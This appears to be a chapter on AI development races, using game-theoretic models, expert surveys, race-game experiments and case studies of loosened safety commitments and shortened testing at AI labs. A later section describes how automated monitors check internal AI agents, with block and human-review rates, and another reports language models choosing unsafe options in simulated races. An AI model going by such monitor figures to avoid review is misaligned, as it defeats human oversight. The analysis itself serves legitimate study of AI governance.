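If the reduction claim holds anywhere, it should hold for development races, where taking care slows developers down. A developer who skips tests to stay ahead of a rival would have less reason to skip them if the rival slowed down too, so an agreement could make both safer. But a developer might skip some tests even with no rivals, and an agreement between racers would not prevent that.

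### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI development race, which later work has extended. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
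3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions hold it back. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

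Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so a high µ means that skill matters more than recklessness.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If n teams all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 therefore settle on s = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

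If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, strong teams take more care than weak ones. If all capabilities are public, a leader that took too much care would give the second team a reason to undercut it, so the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity level e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

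With µ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, and reducing enmity makes it safer. But adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

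Under the joint-actor test, all of the danger in this model comes from failed coordination. Teams that acted together would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is falling behind in the race. A lone team would do the same. Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to merge, which would remove the danger completely if every team joined.

At full enmity, a team that knows it is behind gets a payoff of 0 whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster, so it gains nothing by promising not to undercut the leader. The leader would gain from that promise and could pay the team to make it, but without some such payment, only the leader wants the agreement.

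### Knowing more about rivals

In every row of the table, the chance of disaster rises or stays the same as the teams learn more. Teams that don't know any capabilities have to set their precautions for an average race. Teams that know all the capabilities can tell when the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to decide it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep what they know secret, though they add that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. More information can also lower the risk in their model. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

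The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. In its model, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how steeply. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% when it is 10, which is close to the original model.

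Public information then leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public capabilities are usually safer than private ones. As a historical case of mistaken fear, they cite Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

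Evidence that a rival is keeping its promises makes a safety agreement possible, but not all shared information counts as coordination. Knowing one another's capabilities would not make teams any safer if they had already agreed on complete safety and could enforce the agreement. That knowledge matters only while they are still racing, when it can raise or lower the danger. For example, a company that publishes its latest benchmark scores shows its rivals how close the race is, but not whether it skipped its safety tests.

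In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This is full coordination, because each side gives something up on condition that the other does too. The exchange also gives the weaker side a reason to agree, which it lacked in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### When cooperation pays

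Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would lead AI companies to develop responsibly on the understanding that others would too. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Suppose a company gets a if both it and its rival are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only the rival is careful, and d if neither is. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability p, it should be careful when

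pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each term in the inequality gives one condition that favours cooperation:

- **High Trust:** the company is more confident that its rival will be careful (a higher p).
- **Shared Upside:** mutual care is worth more to it (a higher a).
- **Low Exposure:** it loses less if it is careful alone (a higher b).
- **Low Advantage:** it gains less by exploiting a careful rival (a lower c).
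- **Shared Downside:** a race in which nobody is careful is worse for it (a lower d).

In the earlier assurance game these payoffs were 6, 1, 5 and 3, and a lab needed to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would take care. Changing any one payoff by one point in favor of care lowers that threshold to one-half. Liability for accidents, for instance, makes an unsafe product less profitable whatever the rival does, so it lowers both c and d. Trust can also reinforce itself, because a lab that sees its rival's trust growing has more reason to expect care in return.

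Shared Downside can lower b as well as d, because a disaster that one reckless company causes may also hurt its careful rival. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 1, 8 and 3, subtracting 3 from both labs' payoffs whenever at least one of them goes fast gives 6, −2, 5 and 0, which is an assurance game. The added danger encourages care only if a lab thinks its rival might be careful too. If the rival is certain to go fast, being careful still leaves the lab 2 points worse off than going fast. In Tan's race to deploy AGI, a larger shared loss even widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

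A racer's position in the race also affects how likely it is to be reckless. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would also hurt its rival. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy without any risk.

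A close race is often the most dangerous kind when the states are only moderately hostile. A state that is behind then waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the states are very hostile and the one behind still has a fair chance of winning, it gambles on technology it doesn't understand, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Helping the state that is behind could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, but reducing hostility never increases the danger in this model.

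Safer technology can also make the race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it, both states deploy it at every stage. If the chance is above about 20%, both states can hold back at first and, if the trailing state catches up, deploy only a weaker version. Safety research that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall danger. This is called risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Safety research can't prevent this on its own, but an agreement could stop the states from racing faster when the technology becomes safer.

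The time available for such an agreement may be limited. In Fudenberg and Koh's slowdown model, two firms with equally advanced AI both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research, but race if they are further ahead. This is probably because, in the model, each further advance adds less danger when a firm is already far ahead of safety research.

### What a developer without rivals would accept

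In the models of Armstrong and Stafford and their colleagues, racers who acted together would avoid disaster completely, because the only drawback of delay is that a rival might get there first. Real developers also lose revenue while they wait and pay for the tests they run.

Consider a developer with no rivals that has to decide whether to deploy a system. With probability p the system causes a disaster and the developer loses L. Otherwise the developer gains G. Its expected payoff is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive whenever

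p < G/(G + L).

If a developer would gain 100 from a safe deployment and lose 100 in a disaster, it accepts a disaster risk of up to 50%. If a disaster would cost society 9,900 and the gain is still 100, the highest acceptable risk for society is 100/10,000, or 1%. When the risk is between 1% and 50%, the developer deploys a system that society would be better off without, even with no pressure from competitors.

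A rival raises the risk that the developer will accept. Suppose a rival will deploy a system with a disaster risk of q if the developer waits. The developer would suffer from that disaster too, and would gain nothing if the rival succeeded. Waiting is therefore worth −qL instead of 0, and the developer deploys whenever p is below (G + qL)/(G + L). If the rival accepts a risk of 50%, the developer accepts up to 75%. If the rival then accepts 75%, the developer accepts up to 87.5%, and so on towards 100%.

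| Who decides | Gain counted | Loss counted | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racers, each sure the other will match its risk | 100 | Cancels out | Close to 100% |
| A sole developer | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Two developers acting together | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Society | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The two developers acting together do somewhat better than the sole developer because each would lose 100 in a disaster and they count both losses. Their agreement prevents every deployment with a risk between 33% and 100%. Those deployments are the part of the problem that comes from failed coordination, and in a dangerous race they could easily be the most urgent part. But the agreement still allows every deployment with a risk between 1% and 33%, because both developers want those to go ahead. They would lower their limit to 1% only if their group included everyone who stands to lose.

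Removing a developer's rivals would also give it time to make its system safer, but not much more reason to do so. Suppose another year of work would cut the risk from 40% to 20%. The developer's expected payoff would rise from 20 to 60, so it would give up at most 40 for the extra year, while society would gain 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000.

The size of the gap depends on the assumed gains and losses. If society gained ten times as much as the developer from a successful system, the risk acceptable to society would be about 9% instead of 1%. The developer's own loss is hard to estimate. Its leaders could die in a large enough disaster, which should make them careful, but they might still give little weight to everyone else's deaths. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more in damages than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. They expect a company that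 is certain to finish first to invest in safety only as much as regulators, courts and customers reward it.

They also ask why drug companies, which have much to gain by reaching the market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the losses from their failures. That is, outsiders raised L. If the AI developer above had to bear the whole loss of 9,900, it too would stop at 1%, even without an agreement with anyone.

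Askell and colleagues consider a race to the bottom a collective action problem for the companies only if it leaves safety below the level the companies themselves would prefer, as well as below what is best for society. They believe many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to the social optimum, but they offer little evidence for this.

### Developers who disagree about the danger

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows the probability of disaster. Real developers have to estimate it, and their estimates may be far apart. Suppose that one developer puts the risk of its new system at 5% and its rival puts it at 60%, with the same gain and losses of 100 as before. The optimist expects to earn 90 by deploying, so it would want at least 90 to delay. The pessimist expects to lose 60 if the optimist deploys, so it would pay at most 60 for a delay. No price would be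 acceptable to both, even if each trusts the other completely.

A smaller disagreement need not prevent a deal. If the optimist estimated 20% and the pessimist 70%, the optimist would accept anything over 60 and the pessimist would pay up to 70.

In the first case, the result of the joint-actor test depends on who is right. If the true risk is 60%, both developers would be better off stopping. If it is 5%, they would jointly do better by going ahead, and the remaining problem is the harm to outsiders.

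Askell and colleagues describe how such disagreement makes cooperation harder. The less cautious company sees little harm in racing. The cautious company notices this and expects its rival not to show restraint in return. It also believes that a reckless winner would do more damage. Three of the five conditions therefore get worse at once, even though neither company has become greedier or more hostile.

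As the number of developers grows, the decision to deploy a system tends to fall to the most optimistic one. Suppose a system is so dangerous that no developer would deploy it if they judged it correctly, but each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. The chance that at least one of them deploys it is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Merging the five into one company might bring the chance back to about 10%, or lower if they pooled what they knew. The risk falls because there are fewer separate decisions, so merging could help even if the developers were neither tempted by a prize nor afraid of losing.

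### Estimates from experts

Experts take development races seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its mean severity was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list.

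The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, a similar drop in percentage points but a smaller proportional reduction.

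This might mean experts consider races unusually easy to fix, but the study did not specify the countermeasures, so one expert may have imagined an agreement among companies and another a strict law. The figures are also averages of personal judgments, and the financial threshold is far below what most people would consider the end of civilisation. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five risks picked most often.

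The study's ratings of who is exposed bear more directly on the reduction claim. For almost all of the 24 risks, experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable. They typically rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, because of lawsuits and lost reputation rather than direct harm. Yet the experts placed most of the responsibility for prevention on general-purpose AI developers, governments and other governance bodies. If these ratings are right, a developer's own loss from a disaster is much smaller than society's, as in the calculation above.

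### People and language models in race games

Experiments can show whether people race when they would collectively be better off not racing. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 341 participants online and tested three kinds of race. A player earns 1 point per round if both players are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. Unsafe development also moves a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but a winner who was unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything. The game lasts nine rounds on average.

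Two players who are always safe can expect 118 points between them. Two who are always unsafe can expect about 122 if the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, 54 if it is 60%, and 14 if it is 90%. A pair acting as a team would therefore race at 10%. In the simplified four-strategy game that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse, racing is an equilibrium at 10% and 60%, but at 90% the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the opponent. So 60% is the only one of these risk levels at which racing is an equilibrium even though both players would do better if both stayed safe.

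People did not follow this pattern closely, since they were about as reckless at 90% risk as at 60%. They seem to have been somewhat more reckless at 10%. A figure caption reverses this difference, but the regressions and the reported effects point to less unsafe play at higher risk. Their opponent's previous move mattered more. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made an unsafe move.

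The paper's title emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence for that is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to be unsafe if both players had just been safe, and this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. All of these findings come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their preregistered hypotheses failed. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment can show people failing to coordinate but not how they would treat outsiders.

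Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game in a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. Among the models, GPT-5-nano chose it least often, at 17%. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models had the highest rates, between 73% and 83%. Models with similar overall rates could still respond differently to risk or to an opponent's last move.

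These rates are weak evidence of how AI systems would behave in a real race. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison weren't given this test and may have done better. The rates also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose the unsafe option 6% of the time if the prompt described its company's executive as cautious and 63% of the time if the prompt described the executive as a risk-taker.

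Those larger races come closest here to testing Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that additional competitors usually increase the danger. Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models chose the unsafe option. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a player that can't keep track of the race can hardly respond to the number of competitors.

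## Falling safety standards and pressure against oversight

In the race models, a developer's level of safety is a number that the developer can choose to lower. Real developers have written policies, testing schedules and people who approve releases. Their standards tend to fall in small steps, each with a reason that sounds sensible on its own.

### How a standard falls

Pressure to lower safety standards begins when a safeguard puts a developer at a disadvantage. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons also turns away some honest biologists, and a month of testing delays sales by a month. Before it sold shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about the company.

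When one firm relaxes a safeguard to save money or win customers, its rivals can argue that staying stricter would put them at a competitive disadvantage. They can also argue that strictness no longer protects anybody, because a person who wants dangerous help can get it from the firm that relaxed the safeguard. After a while, customers, staff and regulators treat the lower standard as normal, and the next firm that wants to relax something starts from there.

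The second argument gets stronger with every firm that gives in. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting what they need from any one unguarded model, and can try each firm's model in turn. Their chance of success rises to 75% with two unguarded models and 97% with five. The fifth firm to drop its safeguard adds only about 3 percentage points, so it can truthfully say it made little difference. If one of the five later restores its safeguard alone, the attacker's chance also falls by only about 3 points, but all five acting together could bring it down to zero.

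Whether the firms would want to restore the safeguard together depends on how much of the loss from an attack falls on them. Suppose the safeguard costs each of five firms 1, or 5 in all. If a successful attack would cost the firms 40 between them, they would restore the safeguard together, although none would do it alone. If an attack would cost them only 4 because most of the loss falls on outsiders, they would leave the safeguard off even if they coordinated perfectly.

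### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for AI that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rules cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Systems that reach a "High" level of capability in any of these areas require safeguards before release, and those that reach a "Critical" level also require safeguards during development.

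In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision for the case where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
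- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's stated reason is that a careless release elsewhere would make the world more dangerous and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger. It added the third condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version of the clause, in which OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements". That version comes from OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gives the conditions in the next sentence. Under these conditions, OpenAI could not be the first to cut its safeguards. If a rival cut its own from 10 to 4 on some scale, OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 3.

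Still, the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum safety standard for OpenAI. The first condition is also weaker than it looks, because the fifth firm in the example above could argue that 3 points are not a meaningful increase, and OpenAI makes this judgment itself. A rival at 4 looks reckless while OpenAI stays at 10, but once OpenAI drops to 5, the rival looks almost normal and can cut again with less damage to its reputation.

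The clause only gives permission, so it doesn't prove that any standard has fallen. OpenAI has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act. OpenAI said there that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework too.

If all developers coordinated perfectly and preferred strong safeguards, none of them would give OpenAI a reason to use the clause, so the drop from 10 to 5 is a coordination failure. However, an agreement never to go below 10 would give developers no reason to ask whether 10 was enough to protect the thousands of people whose deaths the framework is meant to prevent.

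### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, it would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the strongest promise, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

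The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for its later revisions. The most relevant ones are these:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic makes a general case that a model is far from a danger threshold, instead of using tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious |
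| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | At that level, the main threats do not depend on an employee stealing the model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry | A collective action problem |
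| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic says it may consider a pause even where its specific promises do not apply | Mostly clarification |

The 2024 and 2025 changes have little to do with rivals. Anthropic was finding its first rules hard to apply, and a company with no competitors might have found the same. Version 2.2 narrowed the standard just as Anthropic had to meet it, in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. That timing invites suspicion, but a company could make such a change under any kind of commercial pressure, or because it had thought harder about the threats.

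Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a clear case of a developer loosening a promise because of competition. The policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

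Anthropic also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The expectation that a rival would drop its safeguards was enough on its own, as it can be in an assurance game.

The policy still has some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. Neither promise covers the case that originally worried Anthropic, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

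The first big test came soon afterwards. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the policy, Anthropic then has its own list of plans to carry out, including keeping a complete record of critical development work and having AI check it for signs of sabotage or theft. It does not promise to meet the harder recommendation for the industry, which is to make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

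According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own by postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopting a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. If he is sincere, the gap between the two waits roughly measures how much caution Anthropic gives up because of its rivals. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can confirm the training delay because they never saw the original date.

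Coordination would not remove all of the reasons for version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) also cited the poor state of testing. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. It also cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of protection against theft by states as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Even developers who trusted each other completely would still face these problems, though they could wait for better tests and security if they were willing to forgo the revenue.

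Investors may not want AI developers to slow down. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worries that Anthropic's stock market listing will increase the pressure on the company to keep its competitive advantage. A pact among developers to slow down together would reassure shareholders who fear that rivals will overtake the company, but not those who want profits sooner.

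The last step in the fall of a standard is for other firms to cite the company that lowered its own. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies might use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not follow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describing the revision as the abandonment of many earlier commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Whether or not the change was honest, it makes later agreements harder, because a company that has withdrawn one promise gives its rivals less reason to rely on the next, and trust is the first condition for cooperation that Askell and colleagues listed.

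### Less time for testing

In 2025, the news site The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training, and had built automated tests to keep up with this "faster cadence". It kept slower expert examinations as a supplement.

A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, because software can run in an hour what once took a team a week. But some questions take time to answer, however much computing power a company has. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

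Some changes have favoured caution over speed. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

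If developers agreed to test for longer, they would run the tests they now skip for fear of losing customers to a rival. As with other precautions, the agreement would not add tests that mainly protect outsiders.

### Taking people out of the decision

A company that lowers a safety standard still checks its systems but accepts worse results. A company under pressure to reduce oversight stops having a person approve each decision, because approval takes too long.

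The pressure to skip oversight grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a programmer takes nine hours to write a piece of software and a colleague takes one hour to review it. Skipping the review cuts the total from ten hours to nine, which makes the firm about 11% faster. If AI writes the same software in six minutes, skipping the review cuts the total from 66 minutes to six, which makes the firm eleven times as fast. The review still takes an hour, and it may be more valuable than before if the AI makes subtle mistakes, but it now accounts for about 90% of the total time.

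Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports figures from Anthropic on how it supervised its own AI agents in August 2026. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system looked for problems afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, went to a human. The figures don't cover how much of the resulting code people read before using it.

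A company with no competitors would probably automate most of this too. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and reading them all, even at one second each, would occupy more than 1,700 people full time. Competition adds to the pressure against slowing the agents to a speed that people can follow. An agreement between rivals could remove that added pressure, but automation would still save wages and time, as it would for a sole developer.

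Competition also limits what outsiders can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish called it a tradeoff, since full disclosure would give others a roadmap for going faster and so increase the danger. That argument would be much weaker if developers had a firm agreement on speed. McCandlish also said the information was commercially sensitive. An agreement would weaken that reason less,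 because even a united industry would have things to hide from customers and newcomers.

In war, a soldier who has to approve each shot may need several seconds, and an enemy weapon that needs no approval can fire first. Bob Work's condition for adopting autonomous weapons, that adversaries would have to adopt them first, describes an assurance game. But reassurance is difficult because a drone that waits for approval may look the same as one that doesn't. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that legislatures and courts can change such incentives for everyone within a country at once, but no authority stands above states.

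Even if two rival powers solved these problems and kept people in control of the weapons they aimed at each other under an agreement, either might still use autonomous weapons against an armed group that had none, to save its own soldiers' lives. The agreement would not remove the added danger to nearby civilians, who would not be party to it.

Pressure to remove people from such decisions can come from a customer as well as from an enemy. Anthropic forbids using its models for autonomous lethal activity and domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to relax its rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Amodei later listed the dispute among the decisions in which Anthropic had put its mission first. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, agreed in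 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these decisions had required substantial sacrifices. Such a refusal is less effective when rival companies are willing to supply the same service. If they all refused together, the Pentagon would have less bargaining power, but its demand for the weapons would not fall.

### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was not watching the road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. The system did not brake because Uber's engineers had deliberately switched it off.

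The engineers had two reasons. They feared that an over-sensitive brake, which stops a car for harmless objects, would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

Only the first reason concerns other firms. If all the companies testing self-driving cars had agreed to keep emergency braking enabled, every car would have made some needless stops, and none would have looked worse than its competitors. But the engineers would still have wanted to impress their chief executive and keep their jobs.

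The second reason is a conflict inside one company. To see how it could arise, suppose, with invented numbers, that a smooth ride is worth 10 to the engineers and 10 to Uber. Switching off the brake adds a 1% chance of a fatal crash, in which the engineers would lose 200 and Uber 5,000. The engineers expect to gain 10 and lose 2, so they switch it off. Uber as a whole expects to gain 10 and lose 50, so it would leave the brake on if its engineers and managers decided together. An analysis that treated Uber as a single stakeholder would miss this conflict.

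If the added chance of a crash were 0.1%, Uber would expect to lose only 5 and would switch off the brake too. Pedestrians would have no say, and they would still be in danger even if Uber were perfectly united and had a perfect agreement with its rivals.

The crash is also a poor example of structural risk in the strict sense, because one actor could have prevented it. If Uber's engineers had left the brake on, Herzberg would probably have lived, whatever other companies did. The pressure on every team in the industry to make similar choices may have been structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that better engineers would have helped less than a change in that pressure, and that the usual obstacle to changing it within a country is that regulators lack money and expertise.

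### Competition that raises standards

Competition may also raise safety standards, a process Amodei calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices also attract good staff. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar influence.

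There is some evidence that one company's safety policy can influence others. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies introduced biological weapons filters like Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began to require policies of this kind. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but according to its own review, this mostly did not happen.

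Imitation spread the first policy and could also spread a weaker one, as GovAI feared with version 3.0. Imitation probably works best for things a job candidate or journalist can see, such as a published policy, and less well for the thoroughness of tests that outsiders don't observe.

In a race to the top, a company has more influence when it is ahead, but Amodei acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Better practices don't justify the faster race if even the best ones fall far short of what superintelligence requires. Amodei grants that a company in second place still has this influence, though less of it, which weakens the case for leading.

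Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that competition affects safety differently across sectors. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and the more aggressive Cruise shut down. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to make their recommendation algorithms more absorbing and faced few consequences for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace harm to a product. It is clear whose car hit a pedestrian, whereas even researchers disagree about what a social media feed does to its users.

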